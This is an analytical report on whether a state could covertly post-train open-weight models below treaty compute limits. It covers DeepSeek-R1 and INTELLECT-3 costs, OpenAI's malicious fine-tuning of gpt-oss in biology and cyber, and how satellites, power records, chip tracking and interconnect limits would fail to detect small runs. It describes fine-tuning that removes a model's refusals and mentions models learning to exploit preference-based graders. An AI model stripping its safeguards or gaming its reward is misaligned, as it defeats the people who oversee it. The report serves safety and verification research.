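The best-known example of cheap RL came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's engineers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with RL alone, without first showing it worked examples. As at Mistral, automatic checks of correctness and format supplied the reward. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem, up from 15.6% at the start of training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

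The 15.6% probably understates what a careful user could have got from the base model, since it comes from the plain prompt that DeepSeek used in training. Even so, the gain was large and took no demonstrations, so a state with a good base model and enough checkable problems does not need a stronger model to copy from.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the final model, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned on a few thousand conversational examples, ran RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples and ran a second stage of RL.

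Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s (an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market), and training R1 took about 80 more hours on the same cluster. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to about 147,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 works out to $2 per chip-hour, so it presumably covers chip rental but not salaries or failed experiments.

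On these figures, turning the base model into R1 added about 5% to the training cost. The true increase could be much smaller. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, estimates of the base model's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. If the base model cost $300 million, the increase would be about 0.1%.

The R1-Zero run can also be set against the limits in MIRI's draft treaty. It lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts at each problem, which makes 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. If the rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on all of them, the cost of 8N FLOP per token gives

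$$8 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.3 \times 10^{6}) \times 10^{4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The draft allows that with a report and approval, and its ban on post-training begins at about six times that level.

### Outside groups and smaller budgets

DeepSeek had made its own base model and knew it well. A state that relied on open-weight models would be more like Prime Intellect, a company that post-trained a base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model, which has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. The company used 512 H200s over two months for supervised fine-tuning, RL and trial runs. That is at most about 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.5 million at the rate implied by DeepSeek's figures.

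Z.ai had already post-trained the same base model to produce GLM-4.5-Air. The table compares the two versions with GLM-4.5, which is more than three times as large, and with a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. MMLU-Pro is a broad academic exam, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has very difficult questions from specialists. All scores are percentages.

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
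|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.5 | 75.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.6 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 15.9 |

Prime Intellect, an outside group, thus got higher scores from the base model on every test than Z.ai, the company that made it. The gain over the base model must be larger than the gain over GLM-4.5-Air, which had already been through Z.ai's post-training. Scores were still rising when Prime Intellect stopped the RL run.

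RL produced only part of INTELLECT-3's gains. Before RL began, Senghaas and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a huge set of worked solutions, many of them written by DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that this method, called distillation, clearly widened the range of problems a model could solve, unlike RL in their experiments. The first fine-tuning stage alone used about 217 billion tokens and, by the formula 6ND, about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is close to the estimate for R1-Zero. The final model outscored DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and programming, so it was more than an imitation of R1.

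Prime Intellect also released its training software, its recipe and its collection of graded tasks. DeepSeek's and Prime Intellect's costs cover work that later groups can partly skip.

Smaller models need far less compute. Liu and colleagues' long run took about 16,000 H100-hours, or $32,000 at $2 an hour. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could supply that many chip-hours in six weeks. Even at peak speed, the chips would have performed less than 6 × 10²² FLOP during the run, and the actual total was certainly lower.

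The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues was even smaller. With 128 problems per step and 8 attempts at each, it generated about 460,000 rollouts. If every rollout had reached the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, the run would have used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fiftieth of the draft's reporting threshold. It raised the model's single-attempt score on MATH500 from 34.5% to 76.3%. But the base model could already solve 96% of those problems within 256 attempts, so the gain came almost entirely from solving them more reliably.

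These small budgets do not apply directly to the largest open-weight models. Kimi K2 has about 20 times as many active parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the Nvidia study, so each token takes about 20 times as much arithmetic, and training it requires far more memory. The runs with the smallest budgets show how much a small model can improve, but a state would care more about improving a model that is already close to a dangerous capability. The budgets of R1 and INTELLECT-3 are a better guide to what that would take.

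### Where cheap training has added less

The largest gains have come in subjects where a program can check the answer, partly because of what developers chose to train and test. Another reason is that when a model has to do the grading, the model in training may learn to score well without doing the task better. DeepSeek therefore avoided such graders for reasoning tasks. In the second RL stage of R1, it used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that the model could learn to exploit them if they were used for longer.

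Checkable problems can also be scarce. For their science training, Liu and colleagues started with 274,000 problems and solutions. They discarded those without a recoverable reference answer, then those where DeepSeek-R1's answer disagreed with the reference, which left 25,000. The second filter removed errors, but it probably also removed some correct problems that were too hard for DeepSeek-R1, which might have been the most useful for training.

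Missing knowledge also limits what post-training can add. If an answer depends on a fact that the model never learned, nearly every attempt will fail and RL will have almost nothing to reward. INTELLECT-3 gained 6 to 8 points over GLM-4.5-Air in mathematics and programming, but only about 1 point on GPQA Diamond and on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger GLM-4.5 stayed ahead. Liu and colleagues found that their model often made no meaningful progress on the harder kinds of puzzle, and traced these failures to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

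The division is only approximate. INTELLECT-3 also gained 8 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects. Its questions require reasoning as well as recall, so the model may have learned to use its existing knowledge better. It may also have learned new facts during fine-tuning, which included 32 billion tokens of worked science problems.

Developers can add missing knowledge, though usually by means other than RL. Before starting RL on Composer 2, Cursor continued pre-training its base model, Kimi K2.5, on a large body of text, mostly code. To test whether this helped, the team trained three versions of a smaller model, with different amounts of extra pre-training but the same fine-tuning and RL. The better a version predicted code before RL, the higher the reward it reached afterwards. A state could do the same in another subject, but it would need a large body of suitable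 text.

Low-compute covert training is therefore likely to help most in subjects like programming, where base models have been trained on a lot of material and tests can check their work within seconds. Gains will probably be smallest where the necessary knowledge is unpublished, or where only a slow physical experiment can show whether an answer is right.

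## Worst-case fine-tuning tests in biology and cyber

The developers of R1 and INTELLECT-3 wanted to improve performance in mathematics and programming. Researchers can test what the same methods could do in a dangerous field by fine-tuning an open-weight model for that field under controlled conditions and measuring its performance. OpenAI ran the most detailed test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. The model has 117 billion weights, of which 5.1 billion are active.

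### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an adversary with technical skill, good RL software, some specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time, but without the means to build a frontier model from scratch. They then acted as that adversary, fine-tuning with the RL methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

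One stage of training cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, with little or no loss in general test scores. Further training aimed to raise the model's skill in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues also tested the model with only its refusals removed, which gave them a fair baseline.

They did not do the same for AI self-improvement, the third field in which OpenAI tracks severe risks. They judged gpt-oss far from dangerous there and thought extra fine-tuning unlikely to change that. They may well have been right, but the omission leaves a gap for a treaty like MIRI's, whose main concern is progress towards superintelligence.

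The researchers used OpenAI's own risk scale, on which a model rates High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High in both biology and cyber. They also compared it with three open-weight models: Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

### Results in biology

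The main biology tests were all written ones. The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on each.

| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | 1 point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
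| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |
| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error |

The baselines for the two procedure tests represent strong experts rather than average ones. But even the median expert scored 42% on published procedures, higher than every model, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card covers a slightly different version of gpt-oss, which is probably why it puts o3 ahead on the multiple-choice test as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more written tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser.

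Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from training the model to use a browser. On the long-answer test, for instance, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Its score above the expert baseline after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it learned much biology.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 was no longer the strongest closed model in biology. OpenAI was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in that field. The comparison with open models overstates gpt-oss's advantage, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools. They therefore underestimated what someone could get out of Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-R1. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little to what was already public, but a treaty's inspectors would have to worry about all of these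 models.

### Results in cybersecurity

The cyber tests included exercises in which the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On professional-level exercises, with 12 attempts at each, fine-tuning raised the score slightly, but within the margin of error. According to OpenAI, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3. Five longer exercises required the model to attack a simulated network, and no model completed any of them without hints.

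Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, and they tried letting the model choose among several possible actions at each step. None of these additions gained more than four points. They then estimated how far sheer repetition would go, using a version of the pass@k formula that allows for a model making the same mistake repeatedly:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}.$$

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α falls below 1 when attempts resemble one another. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. With the fitted values, the model would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching copied software for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

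Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and more training on security exercises did not fix these problems.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. The company argued that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, since on most tests at least one existing model already scored about as well. Outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the evaluation organisation METR, saw an early draft and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

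I put more weight on the first argument than on the second. If developers judge each release by comparing it with existing open models, they can approve a long series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, until one is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. A mistake would also be permanent, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from one hosting site.

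### Why a laboratory is harder to score

In a cyber exercise where the model must retrieve hidden text, a program can check whether it succeeded, so developers can use the same exercise for testing and for RL. Even a long exercise is cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that one run of a simulated attack costs $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

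The outcome of a biology experiment depends on the skill of the person doing it, and may take days or weeks to appear. Developers therefore train and test models on written questions, many of which a program or another model can grade. RL can improve the written answers without showing whether the advice works in the lab.

On this reasoning, fine-tuning should have helped gpt-oss more in cyber than in biology, but the measured gains were larger in biology. This is probably because the biology model could improve by losing its refusals and using a browser, whereas in cyber the released model never refused and browsing rarely helped. A reliable checker makes training possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular run will improve the model much.

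The best evidence on whether scores on written tests carry over to laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of practical tasks without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The models were unmodified, but their safety classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous exchanges) were switched off.

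In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without, a difference well within chance. But there were some signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though that difference just missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

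So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in summer 2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

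Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that written biology scores overstate how much models help beginners with practical work. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

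Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Nobody had fine-tuned the models for the tasks, and newer models and better tools may help more. The trial also studied novices, whereas a state would presumably employ trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

### Stronger open models in 2026

By 2026, developers had begun to accept worst-case tests in principle. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call capability tests after adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open release. They argue that developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, not by how it behaves as released. The safety organisation Concordia AI jointly produced the framework with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. The framework also describes how vetted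 security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published the weights, but that account doesn't mention fine-tuning.

Government evaluators have tested stronger open models in cyber. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a report by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It reports no fine-tuning, so the scores below are closer to a lower bound than to a worst case. The exploit test measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The network attack is the 32-step, 20-hour exercise mentioned above.

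| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the exploit test | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to the most severe level | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, so this was much easier than breaking into a well-protected company. But a year earlier, gpt-oss had failed every simulated network attack in OpenAI's tests, even after cyber fine-tuning, and OpenAI rated most of those exercises as easy. The exercises differ, so they can't be compared precisely, but a better base model seems to have improved performance more than OpenAI's fine-tuning did, probably because the newer models are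 better at long tasks of every kind.

AISI says its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably underestimate those models slightly, because its staff made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance. It adds that the cyber results provide no evidence about other fields. A worst-case estimate for biology would need its own tests.

### What a state could do beyond these tests

The main objection to relying on the gpt-oss study is that a state could spend more than a company spends on a safety test, and might hold better data. The objection is weaker on compute, because the study assumed an adversary with a seven-figure budget, which is of the same order as the cost of training the model. OpenAI's original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Even $1 million would buy 500,000 H100-hours at that price. At 50% utilisation,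 that is about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the post-training cap in MIRI's draft. However, OpenAI's own runs may have cost much less than the budget it assumed for the adversary.

Data is a more serious weakness. The cyber model trained on only 264 exercises, compared with Mistral's 38,000 mathematics problems. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was small and left out some skills. They also used fairly simple tools and expect that better ones could raise the scores. A state that worked for years on one field could improve both the data and the tools, so the test may underestimate what it could achieve. But the state's RL methods might not be as good as OpenAI's, and in that respect the test may overestimate it.

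OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the gpt-oss pre-training data, and Wallace and colleagues also did not test whether further pre-training on that material would supply the missing knowledge. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained on about twice as much biology-related data. After similar training to remove refusals, the two models scored about the same on biology, which suggests that extra data would not bring quick gains.

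*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results for a model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Fine-tuning with little compute restored some of the knowledge that the developers had deliberately left out, although broader recovery was harder. These were also computer tests, so they don't show that anyone could use the recovered knowledge in a laboratory.

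The choice of base model may matter more to a state than any of these limits. The gpt-oss study is fairly good evidence that a well-funded group could not have pushed that model far beyond o3 with the RL methods of 2025. But a treaty signed now would leave Kimi K3 available, so a state would have no reason to start from gpt-oss.

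## Why checks designed for large pre-training runs can miss it

To train Kimi K2 further, a state would still need chips, electricity and skilled staff. Inspectors searching for a large pre-training run look for these, but post-training needs much less of most of them.

### How the signs of a run shrink

In explaining its thresholds, MIRI points out that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips. The table extends this comparison down to 10²³ FLOP, the cap on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty. It assumes H100s running in 16-bit format at 50% utilisation, so every run takes about 23 days. The power figures follow *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which allows about 1 MW for 1,000 chips. The price of $30,000 per chip comes from Baker and colleagues. The last row uses an estimate by the research organisation Epoch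 AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

| | Large run | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| H100s | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Power | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Cost of the chips | $3 billion | $300 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Share of the world's AI chips | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

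Scher and Thiergart give a slightly higher power figure, about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s. At that rate, 1,000 chips would draw 1.2 MW, about as much as 1,100 American homes use. They consider even 6 MW too small to help much in finding a secret data centre.

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The cooling for 100 chips is no more conspicuous than the air-conditioning units on 43% of American commercial buildings.

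Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities with at least about 10,000 chips if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They base this figure on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a small sample but missed all four below 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state actively conceals its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones with as many as 100,000 chips.

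Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, few enough that inspectors could conceivably visit them all. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses also draw about that much power. Even at 10 MW, a steady load doesn't prove that a site is a data centre, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power steadily.

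Chip purchases can be traced only in part. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that others could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 10 of the largest runs in the table or 10,000 of the smallest. A state that already owns AI chips may not need to buy more. Tracking chips from the factory might still miss some, since Baker and colleagues suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt.

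Large pre-training runs also need fast links among thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart see promise in limiting those links. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth for text. This would make it harder for a state to combine many groups into one large run, but it would not restrict a run that fits inside a single group. At 50% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 18 days, provided the model fitted in their memory.

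The number of staff probably shrinks least. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers list for several large models, and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A run a thousandth of the size would still need people who can choose the tasks, write the graders and keep the training stable. But if the state used an existing data centre, it would not need anyone to build one, and a small team is easier to vet. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably reveal small-scale use of a frontier model, because few people need to know about it. Post-training probably takes more people than such use, but far fewer than pre-training.

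### How long a run at the cap would take

The duration of a run depends on how many chips the state uses. With n chips, each with a peak speed of P and a utilisation of u, a run of C FLOP takes

$$t = \frac{C}{n\,P\,u}.$$

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster its draft leaves unmonitored, would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It does not state the number format or the utilisation, but the figure fits 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in an 8-bit format, so 16 of them at that utilisation would take 723 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 72 days to reach 10²³. In a 16-bit format the peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so both times double at the same utilisation.

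Those times are underestimates for RL, which uses the chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the run generating text. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. They do not explain the difference, and both ranges are assumptions for estimating costs, not measurements.

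A rough check against DeepSeek's R1-Zero suggests that 50% utilisation is unrealistic for RL. Its 512 chips ran for 198 hours and could have performed 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at their 16-bit peak speed. The earlier estimate for the run was 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which implies a utilisation of a little over 4%. That estimate assumed an average answer of 10,000 tokens, so the true utilisation could easily be half or twice that, which is still far below 50%.

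The table shows how long a run of 10²³ FLOP would take under different assumptions.

| Number format | Utilisation | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 50% | 72 days | 1.2 days |
| 16-bit | 50% | 146 days | 2.3 days |
| 8-bit | 10% | 1 year | 6 days |
| 16-bit | 10% | 2 years | 12 days |
| 16-bit | 1% | 20 years | 117 days |

The 16-bit rows are probably the better guide, since only one model in Denain and Wu's sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit training.

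A cluster of 16 chips would therefore be slow to do RL at the scale of the cap. This is somewhat reassuring, because MIRI concedes that probably nobody can reliably monitor clusters that small. A cluster of 1,000 chips is more worrying. It draws about 1 MW, a tenth of the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable, and could finish the same training between two monthly inspections. Scher and Thiergart recognise that routine visits may be too infrequent for inspectors to notice when someone moves and uses chips. They suggest continuous camera surveillance at declared sites, which would help only if inspectors knew about the site.

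### What the verification plans cover

Baker and colleagues set their scope as "the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months". The smallest run that fits is about 2,000 chips for two months, or 2.9 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation in a 16-bit format, that run would use about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 50 times MIRI's cap on post-training. At 10% utilisation, it would still use ten times the cap.

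They add that their methods "do not necessarily enable verifying rules on small-scale AI compute use". Small-scale use here means developing small models, which usually have a narrow purpose, or running a frontier model for a few users. Covert post-training fits neither description, because it uses little compute but produces a large, general model. They give good reasons for excluding small-scale use. Checking it could mean intruding on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware, and it is hard to tell a small violation from statistical noise with methods based on samples and approximations.

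Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but call its compute a "highly imperfect proxy for risk". They hope that any dangerous model would first require an expensive pre-training run, which inspectors could look for. They acknowledge that this hope fails when a generally capable model is already widely available and fine-tuning supplies the dangerous skill it lacks, and they leave open how to verify compliance in that case.

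In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so checks would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They make this assumption to deal with large runs split into pieces, but inspectors in small data centres would also have a better chance of finding a small run. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, although a few years of serious work might make it possible.

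Few proposals give inspectors a post-training limit to check. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's sets a numerical one. Another would instead require a licence for changes that make a model more capable.

### The argument and its premises

The case that inspectors could miss covert post-training rests on three premises:

1. The state does not have to pay for pre-training, because it already has a permitted base model.
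2. Useful further training takes few chips and little power compared with pre-training.
3. The smaller a run is, the less likely inspectors are to notice it.

If all three hold, inspectors who would reliably catch a state pre-training a new model could still miss one that improves an old model.

The premise about pre-training is the most secure, at least for open-weight models. If anything, it understates what the state saves. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A state that downloads a finished model benefits from much of that work too. But it can't start from the strongest closed models unless it built or stole them.

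FLOP counts understate how much hardware time the extra training needs. If pre-training runs at 25% utilisation and RL at only 5% to 10%, an RL run at MIRI's cap uses about 3% as much compute as Kimi K2's pre-training but 8% to 17% as many chip-hours. Low utilisation therefore helps inspectors, because the state has to hide more chips or hide them for longer.

The state may also need many trial runs before one works. At 10% utilisation, a run at the cap takes about 280,000 chip-hours. If the final run used the same share of total compute as at the three companies, the whole project would take 1.2 to 2.9 million chip-hours. The top of that range reaches the lower edge of what Baker and colleagues set out to detect, but it is probably too high, because the companies' spending includes pre-training experiments and a state could follow a published recipe. The state could also spread the trials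 over a year or more.

Even so, post-training has been small in absolute terms. The 512 chips that sufficed for R1-Zero, and later for INTELLECT-3, draw about 0.6 MW, far below what satellites reliably pick out. (Useful RL runs may be growing, which would make this premise weaker.)

How much harder a smaller training run is to detect depends on where the chips are. For a hidden facility, the claim that smaller runs are harder to detect is well supported, since nearly every outward sign fades as the facility gets smaller. Detection also gets harder over time as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, a run of fixed size would need only a tenth of the power after five years.

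If inspectors are checking declared chips, size matters less. Suppose a state declares a million chips and inspectors look at random ones to see whether they are where they should be. If a fraction f is missing, the number they must check for a 90% chance of finding at least one gap is

$$n \approx \frac{2.3}{f}.$$

Inspectors need 22 checks if 100,000 chips are missing, about 2,300 if 1,000 are missing, and about 23,000 if 100 are missing. They can therefore still find small diversions, but with more work. These figures assume that every check is accurate and that the state declared all its chips.

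The chips might also do undeclared work without being moved. In a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, 280,000 chip-hours is 0.4% of the monthly total. Baker and colleagues mention that the time of day alone changed throughput by 1% to 2% when Meta trained Llama 3. Inspectors could average out a regular daily pattern, but they would find it harder to estimate how efficiently each declared job should have run, and Baker and colleagues expect significant error in those estimates. They conclude that power meters and similar sensors are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computing.

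Chips that kept complete and secure records would be the main exception, because those records would show a small run as clearly as a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar point about monitoring every chip individually. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined state, and there could be millions of chips to replace. For now, it is reasonable to accept that smaller runs are less likely to be detected, though the case for this is stronger for hidden chips than for declared ones.

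### Whether an unseen run could matter

One objection is that a run too small to detect is also too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart support this view by describing how better methods let everyone do more with the same compute, so whoever uses the most compute may stay ahead. In that case, if a treaty aims only to control the world's most capable models, inspectors can concentrate on the largest users of compute.

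Once a treaty has stopped large pre-training runs, no new, larger models would appear to overtake a covertly improved one, so a modest gain could put its owner in front. Some dangers also do not depend on who has the best model. For example, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when another state has a better one.

The reply is more convincing when applied to superintelligence, the outcome that worries MIRI most. A run of 10²³ FLOP seems unlikely to turn one of today's models into a superintelligence, although MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute that would take and calls its own thresholds a gamble. The gpt-oss tests also partly support the reply, since OpenAI's fine-tuning seems to have taught the model little new biology or cybersecurity.

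But R1-Zero is a clear counterexample to the general claim. DeepSeek had a capable base model and a program that could check the answers, and it needed only about eight days and roughly 0.6 MW to make the model far better at competition mathematics. Where both conditions hold for a dangerous skill, a training run that satellites would not detect could meaningfully improve a model's ability. MIRI thinks current frontier models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities, and the closer a base model is, the less further training it needs.

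The two limits also need not match. Satellite detection becomes dependable at around 10 MW largely because cooling towers are uneconomic in smaller buildings, and the price of cooling equipment is unrelated to how much training makes a model dangerous.

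## Telling reinforcement learning from inference by network traffic and chip telemetry

A training run too small for satellites to find might still take place in a data centre that inspectors visit. The inspectors could measure the traffic between chips, or the power each chip draws, to try to tell whether the chips are training a model or only running one. Five studies from 2026 tested such methods and mostly found training easy to recognise. None tested reinforcement learning (RL), which is harder to recognise because an RL run consists largely of inference.

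### What training machines send each other

A large pre-training run divides its text among many copies of the model. After each batch, every copy computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the change each weight needs. The copies have to average their gradients before they update, or they would become different models. The gradient has one number per weight, so at every step the copies exchange about as much data as it would take to send the whole model.

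Copies that serve users have nothing to average. Each one receives text and returns text, whatever the others are doing.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradient takes up 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, and each copy both sends and receives that much. If a step lasts 10 seconds, the average traffic is

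$$\frac{2 \times 1.34 \times 10^{12}}{10} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bytes per second}.$$

For inference, they assume that a group of 72 chips runs the model and that each chip handles 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, that makes

$$72 \times 10{,}000 \times 2 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}.$$

Rounded to convenient powers of ten, training needs 10¹¹ bytes per second and inference needs 10⁶, a 100,000-fold difference. The step length and chip speed are rough guesses, but the gap would still be wide if both were wrong by a factor of ten.

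An interconnect limit of the kind Scher and Thiergart suggest exploits this gap. It caps only the traffic between groups of chips, because a model too large for one chip needs fast links within its group even for inference. At a cap of 1 MB (10⁶ bytes) per second, sending one gradient of this size would take more than two weeks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related control, encrypted links that would restrict how many chips a cluster can join.

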